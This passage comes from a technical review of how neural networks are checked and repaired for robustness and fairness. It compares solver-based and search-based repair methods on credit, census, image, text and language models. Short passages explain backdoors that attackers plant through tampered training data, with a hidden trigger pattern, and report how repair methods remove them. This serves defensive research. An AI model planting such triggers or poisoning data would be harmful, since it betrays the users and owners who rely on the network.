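Zhang and Sun's main theorem gives a weaker guarantee than a verifier's proof. It establishes only that an updated network is "expected" to be fair, because the effects of the attribute cancel on average. Actual training uses a limited number of random replacements, so a small influence could remain and change the decision about somebody close to the boundary. Larger samples make this less likely but don't rule it out. Zhang and Sun verified the starting networks but only tested the trained ones, on the people in the test data. Running Fairify on the trained networks would have been a stronger check, if it could finish.

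A lender could rule out discriminatory pairs more simply by leaving the protected attribute out of the network's inputs. Zhang and Sun compare their method with ordinary training and three other fairness methods, but not with this one, so it is unclear what the random replacement adds.

### When the specification is wrong

A verifier checks the property it is given, which may not be the one its user wanted. The usual robustness specification makes no exception for small changes that also alter the right answer. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a handwritten 0 that already looks a little like a 6. If a small change makes the network answer 6, the verifier reports a counterexample, even though a person might agree with the network.

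Afzal and colleagues measured how often this happens by running α,β-CROWN on networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They ran each counterexample through other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for photographs, and counted it as a false alarm if about 30% of them gave the same new answer as the network. By this measure, 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) were false alarms for one digit network, and 12 of 615 (2.0%) for one photograph network.

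The researchers also checked these images by eye, which raised the counts to 79 (11.4%) and 35 (5.7%). They report the first percentage as 12.9%, which doesn't match their counts. By either figure, most of the counterexamples were real mistakes, so wrong specifications explain only a small part of the brittleness that verifiers find in these networks.

Afzal and colleagues then tried a more lenient specification, which allows any answer that enough classifiers in the group rated as plausible for the original image. False alarms for the digit network fell to 3.2%. The number of successful proofs rose from 1,572 to 1,682 across three digit networks and two sizes of change. However, the specification now depends on other classifiers, which may make the same mistakes as the network. The manual check found that 13 of the 48 digits the group had classed as false alarms were real errors.

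The opposite error is more dangerous, and Afzal and colleagues did not try to count it. A verifier might prove that a network answers 0 throughout a region where some images clearly show a 6. The proof would be correct, but it would mean that the network is wrong about those images. Such regions probably exist at the tolerances researchers use, since Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that no longer matched their labels after changes of up to 8/255. This error becomes more likely as the tolerance grows, even though the robustness proof sounds more impressive.

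Verification against a fairness specification can also fail a fair network or pass an unfair one. The only counterexample a verifier finds may be an impossible person, such as a female husband in the Census Income data, unless the specification excludes such combinations. A lender's network may also be proved never to change a decision based on race, yet still reject almost every applicant from a mainly Black neighbourhood.

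## Trials of repair with a guarantee

When a verifier finds a counterexample, the network's owner still has to correct the network. Retraining it from scratch takes a lot of computation, and the original data may be private or lost. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, takes less but can make the network lose much of what it had learned. When fine-tuning fails, an engineer can't tell whether no repair exists or whether different settings would have found one. Some researchers therefore calculate the new weights with a solver, which either returns weights that meet the specification or proves that no permitted change can meet it.

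### The repair problem

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a faulty network and a list of inputs that it gets wrong. A good repair has four aims:

- correct every listed input (efficacy);
- correct similar inputs too (generalisation);
- leave the answers to dissimilar inputs alone (locality);
- run in a reasonable time (efficiency).

The method guarantees that the repaired network gets every listed input right. It also finds the smallest change to one layer's weights that achieves this, which should help with locality. But a small change in weights can still alter many decisions, so generalisation and drawdown were measured by experiment.

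### Why one weight does two jobs

Sotoudeh and Thakur explain the main difficulty with a network that has a single input x, between −1 and 2:

h1 = ReLU(−x)

h2 = ReLU(x)

h3 = ReLU(x − 1)

y = −h1 − h2 + h3

Between 0 and 1, only h2 is active and y = −x. Above 1, h3 is active too and y stays at −1. Suppose an engineer doubles the weight from x to h3, so that h3 = ReLU(2x − 1). Where h3 is active, y is now x − 1. But the weight also controls where h3 becomes active, which is now x = 0.5 instead of x = 1, so the new formula applies to inputs that the engineer may not have meant to change.

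In a deep network, changing one weight can switch many neurons on or off, and each switch changes how the output responds to further changes. Repairing even a single layer is therefore NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. An earlier tool that tackled the problem directly ran for days on an aircraft network and repaired only three inputs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the difficulty by pairing two copies of the network in what they call a decoupled network. The activation copy keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The value copy calculates the output using the on-or-off states from the activation copy. Before the repair, the copies are identical, so the pair gives the same answers as the original network. The repair changes only one layer of the value copy, so no neuron switches on or off. For any fixed input, the output is then a constant plus a weighted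 sum of the changes.

In the example, suppose y should be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, where it is now −0.5. It should also be between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5, where it is now −1. Let Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to the weights from x to h2 and h3, and let Δ4 be the change to the constant in h3. Then

y at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5·Δ2

y at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5·Δ2 + 1.5·Δ3 + Δ4

The task is now to make |Δ2| + |Δ3| + |Δ4| as small as possible while keeping both outputs within their limits. This is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently even with many unknowns. The smallest solution is Δ2 = 0.6, Δ3 ≈ 1.133 and Δ4 = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2. If the limits had contradicted each other, the solver would have proved that no change to this layer could work.

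The same method can repair a network's outputs for a range of inputs. Within each linear piece of a ReLU network, the output is highest and lowest at the corners of the piece, so the solver only needs to constrain the output there. To keep y between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, it constrains the output at 0.5, at 1.5 and on both sides of 1, where two pieces meet. Reducing the weight from x to h2 by 0.2 satisfies these constraints.

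However, decoupling can make a network's output jump when a neuron switches on. This never happens in an ordinary ReLU network, because the neuron's value is zero at that point. After the first repair above, y jumps from about −1.6 just below x = 1 to about −0.47 just above it. A repair of this kind could therefore introduce new brittleness between two almost identical inputs, and the trials described next did not test for it. A decoupled network also needs roughly twice as much computation for each answer.

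### Photographs, foggy digits and aircraft

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the method on three networks. One was SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, which they cut down to nine ImageNet classes. It correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary photographs but only about 18% of natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that commonly fool image classifiers. For example, it labelled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. The largest repair list contained all 752 natural adversarial examples in the nine classes.

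Another network, which read handwritten digits, was right on 96.5% of clean images but only 20% of the foggy images in the repair list. For each of 100 digits, the specification required the right answer at every point on the line from the clean image to the foggy one, and so at every amount of fog in between. The last network gave advice on avoiding aircraft collisions. Its specification covered ten flat slices through a five-dimensional range of situations in which the network sometimes gave forbidden advice.

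The table compares the solver with fine-tuning the whole network. Gains and drawdown are in percentage points. Where fine-tuning has two figures, they come from two choices of settings, always in the same order.

| Repair list | Method | Gain on similar inputs | Drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 752 photographs | solver | not measured | 5.3 | 8 minutes |
| 752 photographs | fine-tuning | not measured | 15.4; 13.4 | 82 minutes; 153 minutes |
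| 100 foggy digits | solver | 42.9 | 2.4 | 11 minutes |
| 100 foggy digits | fine-tuning | 37.7; 60.0 | 31.4; 3.2 | 3 seconds; 2 seconds |
| 10 aircraft slices | solver | 94.7 | 0 | 21 seconds |
| 10 aircraft slices | fine-tuning | 96.0 | 11.9 | stopped after 78 minutes |

The solver met the specification in all three trials. For the photographs, it found a repair in seven of the ten layers it tried, proved that two had none, and ran out of time on the other. The drawdown of 5.3 points is for the best layer, which Sotoudeh and Thakur chose using the same images on which they report the drawdown, so the figure is probably a little too low. They could not test generalisation because the photographs had no common feature. The trial therefore shows that the method can correct a given set of 752 mistakes, but not that the repaired network would do better on other unusual photographs.

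The digit results support the solver less strongly than Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest. With the better settings, fine-tuning raised accuracy on new foggy images from 19.5% to 79.5%, compared with 62.4% for the solver, and its drawdown was only slightly larger. An engineer with time to try several settings might well prefer fine-tuning. But with the other settings, fine-tuning destroyed almost a third of the network's correct behaviour, and with a list of 50 digits those settings left the network's accuracy close to chance. Fine-tuning also provides no guarantee for amounts of fog between the tested points.

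The aircraft trial is the most convincing. The solver corrected 5,176 of 5,466 similar mistakes outside the ten slices and broke none of 5,466 correct answers, while fine-tuning broke 650.

### What later methods changed

Later researchers changed where the correction is made and what it can guarantee. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) changes weights inside a single layer until the neurons' on-or-off pattern for a failing input matches the pattern typical of correctly classified inputs. In 2023, Tao, Thakur and colleagues published a repair method that preserves the network's architecture, so the repaired network doesn't have to run as a decoupled pair. Fu and Li left the original weights alone and added a small network for each faulty linear piece to correct the original network's output on that piece.

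These methods constrain the output for one input at a time, whereas global robustness and individual fairness compare the outputs for two inputs. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) searches for faulty pairs without trying them one by one. If two inputs no more than a distance D apart get outputs that differ by more than ε, the output must change at a rate above ε/D somewhere between them. So it is enough to look for linear pieces steeper than that, and then find the smallest change to the last layer that makes them flat enough.

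Fu and colleagues tested repair on German credit data, requiring that a change in a person's age alone move the network's output by at most 0.01. Before the repair, 75.5% of the sampled pairs exceeded this limit. Repairing 30 sampled areas lowered that share to 0.0% after rounding, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.6%. But a search after the repair found differences as large as 0.028, so the network still broke the limit in places. A complete guarantee requires finding and repairing every steep piece, which quickly takes too much computation as networks grow.

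### Repairing a network for everyone who is alike

Ma and colleagues use the loan network to illustrate ProF, a method for repairing individual fairness. ProF starts with 100 training records and draws the neighbourhood described in the first section around each one. The tolerance for ordinary features is zero unless the user sets a larger one. The repaired network must give everyone in a neighbourhood the same decision.

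ProF first works on all the layers except the last. For each neighbourhood, it computes bounds on the network's features, the values that the last layer receives. Wide bounds mean that similar people may look very different to the last layer, so ProF uses 200 steps of gradient descent to shrink them. It minimises

the average over the 100 records of (current total width of the bounds ÷ original total width)

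plus the ordinary classification error on a small set of training records. In the loan network, h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 14, so the total width is 28. If training halved both ranges, the ratio would be 0.5.

Narrower bounds make unequal decisions less likely but don't rule them out, so ProF uses a solver to repair the last layer. Each neighbourhood gets a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If z is 1, the lowest possible score in the neighbourhood must be at least zero, so the network accepts everyone in it. If z is 0, the highest possible score must be below zero, so the network rejects everyone. The solver looks for the smallest total change to the last layer's weights and constant that satisfies all 100 conditions.

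Standard solvers don't handle the problem well in this form because the score multiplies two unknowns, the new weights and the features. Ma and colleagues remove the product with duality, a standard technique that replaces the search for the worst features with a search for multipliers that give a provable bound on the score. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The number of these variables depends on the number of repair records, not the size of the network, which helps with larger models, although solving time can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

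Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks for the Census Income, COMPAS, German credit and bank marketing data, in nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They compared it with three methods that offer no guarantee. Flipping retrains the network on records with altered protected attributes, CARE tries to identify the neurons responsible for the bias and adjusts them, and GRFT trains the network to reduce the difference in output within discriminatory pairs. The table gives averages over the nine trials. The reductions are in the share of people, or of 100,000 random inputs, where changing the protected attribute could change the decision.

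| Method | Repair records still unfair | Reduction, full dataset | Reduction, random inputs | Accuracy lost (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 3.56% | 60.91% | 60.27% | 1.81 | about 1 second |
| CARE | 3.33% | 56.99% | 27.24% | 2.37 | 244 seconds |
| GRFT | 2.78% | 71.44% | 72.67% | 3.32 | about 1 second |
| ProF | 0% | 95.93% | 93.16% | 2.27 | 18 seconds |

ProF's advantage is large and doesn't come from sacrificing more accuracy, but the averages depend heavily on two trials. Those trials, on age in COMPAS and Census Income, account for almost three quarters of the original unfairness in the full datasets, and ProF removed nearly all of it in both. For race in Census Income, ProF reduced the share of affected people only from 4.15% to 1.48%, while GRFT reduced it to 0.64%.

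ProF also remained effective under stricter specifications. When two protected attributes could change together, the reductions were about 93% on the full datasets and 90% on random inputs, and accuracy fell by 2.9 points on average. When people with small differences in an ordinary feature, such as one hour of work per week, also counted as similar, both reductions were about 92%.

### The accept-everyone trap

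A solver can satisfy a fairness specification by giving everyone the same decision, as the loan network shows. Its score is 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2, and the neighbourhood of the applicant at (4, 0) covers the whole input range. The sum h1 + h2 never exceeds 16, so changing both output weights from −0.1 to −0.06 raises the lowest possible score to 1 − 0.06 × 16, or 0.04. The network then accepts everyone, including the applicant at (8, 1), who used to score −0.6, so no discriminatory pair remains.

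Looser bounds demand a larger change, as the three bounds on h1 + h2 from the previous section show.

| How the solver bounds h1 + h2 | Highest sum it allows for | Largest size of both weights that it can prove safe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 28 | 0.036 |
| Triangular relaxation | 19.6 | 0.051 |
| Exact values | 16 | 0.0625 |

Weights of −0.06 are fair, but a solver that uses either kind of approximate bounds cannot prove it and must shrink the weights further. ProF uses the tighter kind, and in Ma and colleagues' trials it was consistently more accurate than a version with plain intervals.

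The solver accepts everyone because that takes a smaller change than rejecting everyone. For an applicant at (0, 0), both neurons are zero and the score is 1, so rejecting everyone would require lowering the constant by more than 1. The calculation does not include whether the applicants can repay their loans.

With a tolerance of 1, any repair of this neighbourhood has to give the whole population the same decision. If the tolerance is zero, and only age may vary within a neighbourhood, a more useful repair exists. Changing the constant to 0 and the weight on h2 to +0.1 makes the score 0.1·(h2 − h1). The network then accepts everyone whose spending was at or below its usual level and rejects everyone else, whatever their age. But this repair takes a total change of 1.2, while accepting everyone takes only 0.075, so a solver that minimises the change will never return the more useful repair.

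Fu and colleagues rely on an extreme version of the same trick to prove that their method always finds a repair. If no other solution exists, the method can set every weight in the last layer to zero.

Real repairs have some protection against this, because 100 neighbourhoods can get different decisions and the first stage of ProF also trains for accuracy. On Census Income, the repaired networks were right 82% to 84% of the time. Predicting the more common answer for everyone would be right about 76% of the time, so these networks still distinguish between people. The German credit results are less reassuring. Both repaired networks were right 69.67% of the time, and the test found no unfair decisions among 100,000 random inputs. But 700 of the 1,000 applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so a network that accepted everyone would also be right about 70% of the time. Ma and colleagues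 don't report how many people each network accepts, so we can't tell whether the repaired networks do this. A lender should compare the share of applicants accepted before and after any fairness repair.

### What the guarantee covers

ProF's guarantee covers the 100 chosen records and everyone in their neighbourhoods. On average, only about nine of the 100 records were unfair before the repair, and in the bank trial only one was. For anyone outside the neighbourhoods, fair treatment depends on the repair generalising. For race in Census Income, the remaining 1.48% amounts to about 720 of the 48,842 people in the dataset, and one automated search still found 74% as many discriminatory pairs as before the repair.

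A lender could add more records, but each would require another whole-number variable. Even a guarantee for every possible applicant would not rule out discrimination through proxies or decisions that are wrong for everyone in a neighbourhood.

### Repairing transformers

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended repair by solver to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. It repaired BERT and DistilBERT, two older models that classify text, on the tasks of deciding whether a review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. The repair lists contained between 47 and 108 sentences that attackers had altered to fool the models.

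Earlier methods with guarantees for transformers changed only the last layer, which has just 1,536 weights in a two-class model. That leaves the solver little room to correct many sentences at once. WARP changes the second-to-last layer, which has about 590,000 weights. A nonlinear function follows that layer, so the effect of a change is not exactly linear. WARP uses a linear approximation of the effect, solves the resulting problem, and repeats with an updated approximation until the actual network classifies every listed sentence correctly by a set margin. This took four to six rounds.

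| Model and task | Listed sentences fixed | General accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on new attacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, reviews | all 108 | 98.2%, 91.4% | 22.3%, 69.0% |
| BERT, reviews | all 105 | 98.5%, 92.7% | 23.2%, 64.7% |
| DistilBERT, sentence pairs | all 47 | 99.2%, 83.8% | 37.4%, 44.1% |
| BERT, sentence pairs | all 50 | 99.0%, 86.2% | 39.3%, 47.9% |

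After repair, the review models were much harder to fool. The sentence-pair models lost 13 to 15 points of general accuracy and still did worse than a coin toss on new attacks. The repairs preserved each model's answers on 200 to 800 protected inputs. Without those inputs, general accuracy fell almost to zero, so the result depends heavily on how well the protected inputs represent ordinary use.

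For a finite list of sentences, this guarantee adds little, because anyone can check it by running the repaired model on the list. Hsu and colleagues also prove that the answer to each sentence stays the same for inputs within a certain distance of it. But they measure that distance between the numbers that enter the repaired layer, so we can't tell directly from the proof which rewordings would leave the answer unchanged.

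A model that writes text poses a further problem, because a biased sentence has no single correct replacement. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to a choice between tokens (words or parts of words). A separate classifier scores the text for toxicity as the model writes it. When the score passes a threshold, FORGE removes each of the last five tokens in turn to find the one that contributes most to the toxicity. It then tries the model's 30 most likely tokens at that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable. A solver looks for a small change to the output layer that makes the most likely acceptable token outscore the main toxic ones by a margin. This calculation is exact because no nonlinear function follows the output layer. Finally, the model writes the whole text again, and FORGE undoes the change if toxicity has risen by more than 0.02.

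Hsu and colleagues tested FORGE on five models with up to about 3 billion parameters, using at most 42 problem prompts. They measured bias on 1,886 other prompts, as the differences in toxicity between texts about different gender groups. The solver version reduced bias by 70% to 88%, but it also made the models 6% to 20% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. Another version, which edits middle layers without the guarantee for individual tokens, reduced bias by 78% to 99.5% and harmed prediction of ordinary text slightly less.

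The guarantee for a token holds only if the text before it stays the same, since different text would change the numbers that reach the output layer. The limit on toxicity is also loose. FORGE may make up to 15 changes for one prompt, and if each raised toxicity by 0.02, the total rise would be 0.3, three times the threshold that triggers a repair. Average toxicity fell by at least 70% in the trials, but this reduction is not part of the guarantee.

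Fine-tuning all the weights on the same few prompts reduced measured bias by 84% to 97%, but it raised perplexity to between five and almost 300 times its original level. This was a version of the accept-everyone trap, because the models had largely lost the ability to write, and meaningless text is no more offensive about one group than another.

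## Trials of repair without a guarantee, and what repairs cost

Most repair methods, such as fine-tuning, search for better weights without using a solver. They can therefore handle larger networks, but only tests can show whether a repair worked and how much correct behaviour it broke.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into three families, which are based on different assumptions about what causes failures.

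Model-level methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, usually to fill gaps in its training data. FSGMix, for example, samples images that the network gets wrong, estimates what they have in common, and makes two altered copies of every training image to match. HUDD groups the images that the network gets wrong by the activity they cause inside it, then retrains it on new images that resemble typical members of each group. Apricot trains 20 copies of the network on different parts of the data. For each mistake, it moves the original network's weights towards those of copies that get the case right and away from those of copies that get it wrong.

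Layer-level methods assume that particular layers learned poorly. 3M-DNN splits the network into sections and searches for the smallest change to a section that corrects the failure. Some layer-level methods use solvers or verifiers, so they overlap with the methods in the previous section.

Neuron-level methods assume that a few neurons or weights cause the failure and change only those. In principle, this should do the least damage to the rest of the network.

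### How CARE finds and changes suspect neurons

CARE is the neuron-level method that Ma and colleagues compared with their solver. Sun, Sun and colleagues, who developed it, demonstrate it in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) on a Census Income network with 139 neurons. This network predicted a high income for men and for women at rates that differed by 1.30 percentage points. For the demonstration, they set a limit of 1 point on this difference, which they say is probably too strict for real use.

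CARE first estimates how much each neuron contributes to the bias. It generates pairs of records, x and x′, that differ only in sex. It then holds one neuron at a fixed value β, whatever the input, and calculates

the average of | N(x) − N(x′) | with the neuron held at β,

where N is the network's score for a high income. Two neurons can be active at the same time even if only one of them affects the bias. Holding a neuron fixed separates its own effect from that of others that merely vary with it.

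For example, in the loan network from the first section, the applicants at (4, 0) and (6, 0) score 0.2 and −0.2, a difference of 0.4. Holding h1 at 5 for both changes the scores to 0.1 and −0.1, which halves the difference. Holding h2 at 5 does the same, so the two neurons are equally responsible and CARE would have no basis for choosing between them. In the Census network, a few neurons contributed more than the rest. CARE examined all the neurons in two minutes, using about 12,400 generated samples, and selected the 13 with the largest contributions.

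It then searches for new weights for those neurons with particle swarm optimisation, a method inspired by flocks of birds. Twenty candidate sets of weights, called particles, move through the range of possible values. In each round, every particle updates its velocity and position:

velocity ← 0.8·velocity + r1·(its own best position − position) + r2·(best position of any particle − position)

position ← position + velocity

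Here r1 and r2 are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. Each particle therefore keeps some of its previous motion and drifts towards the best weights found so far. The best weights are those with the lowest value of

(1 − α)·(share of sampled pairs that get different decisions) + α·(1 − accuracy).

Sun and colleagues set α to 0.8 in this example, so a drop of one percentage point in accuracy counts as much as a rise of four points in the share of discriminatory pairs. The search stopped after 17 rounds because the last ten had brought no improvement. The gap between men and women fell from 1.30 to 0.70 points, but accuracy fell by more, from 88% to 86%.

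Across six combinations of dataset and protected attribute, CARE reduced the gap between groups by 62% on average. The reduction varied widely even within the German credit network, where it was 99% for age and 28% for sex.

The trial's results may look better than they are, for two reasons. The credit network was right 100% of the time before and after repair, although other networks in this report reach only about 75% on the same data. Sun and colleagues probably measured its accuracy on records it had trained on, in which case the figure is weak evidence of how it would perform on new applicants. They also picked a different α for each network after comparing the results. In the bank marketing network, repair reduced the gap from 5.4 points to between 0.1 points, with α at 0.1, and 3.7 points, with α at 0.9.

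### Whether it matters which neurons change

Sun and colleagues also ran the search on neurons chosen in other ways. The table averages the results for the six fairness repairs.

| Neurons changed | Reduction in the gap | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CARE's choice | 62% | 1.5 |
| Chosen by gradients | 74% | 17.8 |
| Chosen at random | 74% | 11.8 |
| All neurons | 68% | 20.1 |

Repairing randomly chosen neurons reduced the gap more than repairing the neurons CARE chose, probably because of the accept-everyone trap from the previous section. After the other three kinds of repair, the Census networks were right between 70% and 78% of the time, and giving everyone the more common answer would be right about 76% of the time. These networks may have become fairer mainly by no longer distinguishing between people. CARE's choice of neurons seems to have protected accuracy, but it would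 have ranked last on a test that measured only the gap.

The choice of neurons matters much more for backdoors. A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, so that a hidden pattern, such as a white square in the corner of an image, makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. In three image networks, CARE reduced the success rate of such attacks from over 98% to under 1%. Changing random neurons reduced it by only about 6% on average.

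*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHARPEN, a newer method that shows the same contrast. It ranks neurons by their estimated contribution to the faulty output. For one backdoor, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced the attack's success by 99%, while changing random ones reduced it by less than 1%. For racial bias in a Census network, changing the top-ranked neurons reduced the measured unfairness by 91%, but changing random ones still reduced it by 36%, and changing even the lowest-ranked ones reduced it by 17%.

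Bias therefore seems to be spread over more neurons than a backdoor. That would make sense if networks infer a trait from many weak signals, as the section on theory suggested, whereas a backdoor depends on a single pattern. So a method's good results on backdoors are weak evidence that it can find the source of a bias.

Over five fairness repairs, SHARPEN reduced unfairness by an average of 78% and accuracy by about 2%. A rival method that freezes the outputs of suspect neurons reduced unfairness by 68% and accuracy by about 4%. The backdoor results are less useful in practice, because SHARPEN finds the suspect neurons by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack, and an owner who still had that version could go back to it.

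Sun, Chen and colleagues also ran CARE on networks of different sizes. On VGG13, which classified small photographs, CARE cut the success rate of three backdoors by about 98%, but accuracy fell by up to 13%. On VGG16, which took much larger photographs, CARE ran for an average of 11 hours and cut backdoor success by less than 2%.

### FairFLRep and disparities between groups

CARE looks for suspect neurons by changing a trait in a person's record, which nobody can do cleanly in a photograph. FairFLRep (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of people instead, so it works on both photographs and tables.

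FairFLRep calculates two numbers for each weight in the network's last layer. The gradient shows how strongly the network's error responds to the weight, and the forward impact measures how much of the final answer passes through it. FairFLRep calculates both numbers separately for each group and gives priority to weights that contribute to errors about the disadvantaged group. It keeps every weight for which no other weight scores higher on both numbers. It then uses a particle swarm to search for new values that minimise a fairness measure chosen by the user, such as the difference between the groups' acceptance rates or false positive rates.

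Unlike CARE's search, this one includes no term for accuracy. A network that accepted everyone would score perfectly on all four measures offered, so the accuracy of the repaired networks needs to be checked separately.

Openja and colleagues tested FairFLRep on four collections of face photographs and four tabular datasets of personal data, including COMPAS and Census Income. They ran each repair 30 times to allow for chance. They compared FairFLRep mainly with Arachne, which finds the weights responsible for ordinary mistakes, and adapted Arachne by giving it mistakes about the disadvantaged group. They also tested a hybrid that combined Arachne's choice of weights with FairFLRep's search. For the tabular datasets, they added a comparison with retraining the network on generated discriminatory records. The table below counts statistically clear differences and leaves out ties. Its rows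 for personal data cover three of the four fairness measures.

| Data | FairFLRep compared with | Comparisons | Fairer | Less fair | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, bias by gender | Arachne | 32 | 29 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
| Faces, bias by gender | hybrid | 32 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Personal data | Arachne | 21 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Personal data | retraining | 18 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

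Networks repaired with FairFLRep were almost always fairer than those repaired with Arachne or retrained, but they were usually less accurate. Openja and colleagues describe FairFLRep as preserving accuracy. This can be true even though Arachne's networks were usually more accurate, because Arachne is designed to correct mistakes and can raise accuracy above the original level. A company that chose FairFLRep over retraining would accept more wrong decisions in exchange for more equal ones. Arachne sometimes left a network less fair than before, which shows that correcting mistakes does not necessarily reduce bias.

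FairFLRep and the hybrid tied on fairness in 23 of 32 comparisons, which suggests that most of FairFLRep's advantage comes from searching for fairer weight values, not from finding the weights responsible for the bias. The choice of weights helped more on photographs when the bias concerned race or age and the network was predicting gender.

### Sixteen methods under the same conditions

Developers usually test a repair method on data they choose, and some have used part of the test data to make the repair. Both practices make published results hard to compare. You et al. found 36 methods in the literature and excluded 19 that they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt, and one for its age. They ran the other 16 three times each on five image classifiers. Every method had one set of images to make the repair, another to choose the best version, and a third for the final test. The repairs targeted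 ordinary wrong answers, so the trial measured fairness only as a side effect.

The networks ranged from an eight-layer reader of handwritten digits, which was right 97.9% of the time, to a 249-layer ImageNet classifier, which was right 71.7% of the time. You and colleagues used five measures:

- accuracy, as a change relative to the original, so that a fall from 80% to 79.2% counts as −1%;
- repair rate, the share of originally wrong test answers that became right;
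- new errors, the share of all test images that the network got right before the repair and wrong after it;
- attack success, the rate at which small adversarial changes fooled the network;
- group gap, the difference between two groups in the network's confidence in the favourable answer, averaged over cases that deserve that answer and cases that don't.

New errors are a direct measure of drawdown. Accuracy shows only the balance between them and the corrected mistakes.

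| | Model-level | Layer-level | Neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods tested | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Methods that worked on all five datasets | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Average change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
| Average repair rate | 14.8% | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Average share of new errors | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

Changing the whole model corrected the most mistakes, which is some evidence against the idea that a few bad neurons cause them. However, these averages leave out five repairs, all at the model level, that reduced accuracy by more than 10%. Counting each as a 10% loss would change the model-level average from +0.17% to about −1.5%, the worst of the three. An engineer would notice such a large loss and discard the repair, so the table fairly describes the repairs that somebody might use, but it overstates the chance that a model-level method will produce one.

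Few of the usable repairs helped much. Of 63 combinations of method and dataset, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those were at the model level.

Results also worsened as networks grew. Apricot corrected over 70% of the digit reader's mistakes and raised its accuracy by 1.18%, but took nearly 14 hours. In a 69-layer network, it corrected 2.6% of the mistakes and accuracy fell slightly. On the 249-layer ImageNet network, it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Arachne corrected about 0.3% of that network's mistakes, and 3M-DNN ran out of memory. The larger networks also had harder tasks, so size may not be the only cause. Methods that fine-tuned on altered or selected images, such as FSGMix and HUDD, worked best on the largest network.

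### What a repair breaks

The following results come from a network that sorts photographs of faces into two classes, with race as the protected attribute. The second and third columns give relative changes, and an increase in either is worse.

| Method | Attack success | Gap between racial groups | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot (model) | +6.8% | −30.5% | 1.92% |
| HUDD (model) | +4.1% | −23.8% | 1.32% |
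| 3M-DNN (layer) | −11.2% | +44.1% | 3.24% |
| CARE (neurons) | −1.1% | −4.1% | 1.82% |
| I-REPAIR (neurons) | −6.0% | +8.9% | 5.75% |
| INNER (neurons) | −0.1% | −33.7% | 1.43% |
| GenMuNN (neurons) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GenMuNN corrected nothing on this network or on three of the other four, so it did no harm there. I-REPAIR, which adjusts the weights with the most influence on the failures, broke about 114 of the 1,976 test answers. 3M-DNN made the network harder to attack but widened the gap between racial groups by 44%. This added less than 0.01 to an original gap of about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1.

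INNER, which identifies suspect neurons by the features they represent, had the best fairness result on this network. After INNER repaired the digit reader, however, attacks on it succeeded 99.7% of the time, a relative increase of 23%. You et al. found no method that was among the best on every measure.

Overall accuracy can hide most of the damage a repair does. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections are easier to make, fixed 36.5% of one network's mistakes but introduced new errors on about 12.4% of the images. About a third of the network's answers had been wrong to begin with, so the repair corrected roughly one answer in eight and spoiled about as many, leaving accuracy almost unchanged. For a lender, a similar result would mean that many applicants lost a correct decision because of the repair.

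New errors can also be more dangerous than old ones. In an example from You and colleagues, doctors have learned when to distrust a diagnostic model. After a repair, the model fails on cases where they don't expect it to, and their experience may mislead them.

Attacks on the digit reader succeeded about 80% of the time before repair and 23% after repair with Apricot. This apparent side benefit needs checking, because it is surprisingly large for a method that doesn't train on adversarial examples. Apricot may have made the network more robust, or it may only have flattened the gradients that the attack follows, as several early defences did.

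One remedy is to keep the original network and average its confidence with that of the repaired one. You et al. tried this and four similar methods on Apricot's repair of the face network. Attacks succeeded less often, the gap between groups narrowed, and there were fewer new errors, while accuracy stayed fairly high. But the owner has to run both networks for every decision, and the method hides the damage without explaining it.

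The trial covered only image classifiers, and most methods ran with their developers' recommended settings, which may not suit new networks. CARE was tested on ordinary mistakes, although its developers designed it for bias and backdoors.

The fault may also come from how developers set up the training. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, tested tools for finding problems such as a wrong learning rate or a missing layer. Trying settings at random often beat the most advanced repair tool from software engineering, and no existing method did consistently well on larger models. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did 82% better at repair than the second-best tool. Changing the weights of a finished network would be an indirect way to correct such a mistake.

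### Removing race and gender from a language model's calculations

Large language models have far more weights than any network in these trials, and Hsu and colleagues found that fine-tuning can badly damage such models. Another option is to leave the weights alone and change the model's activations while it runs.

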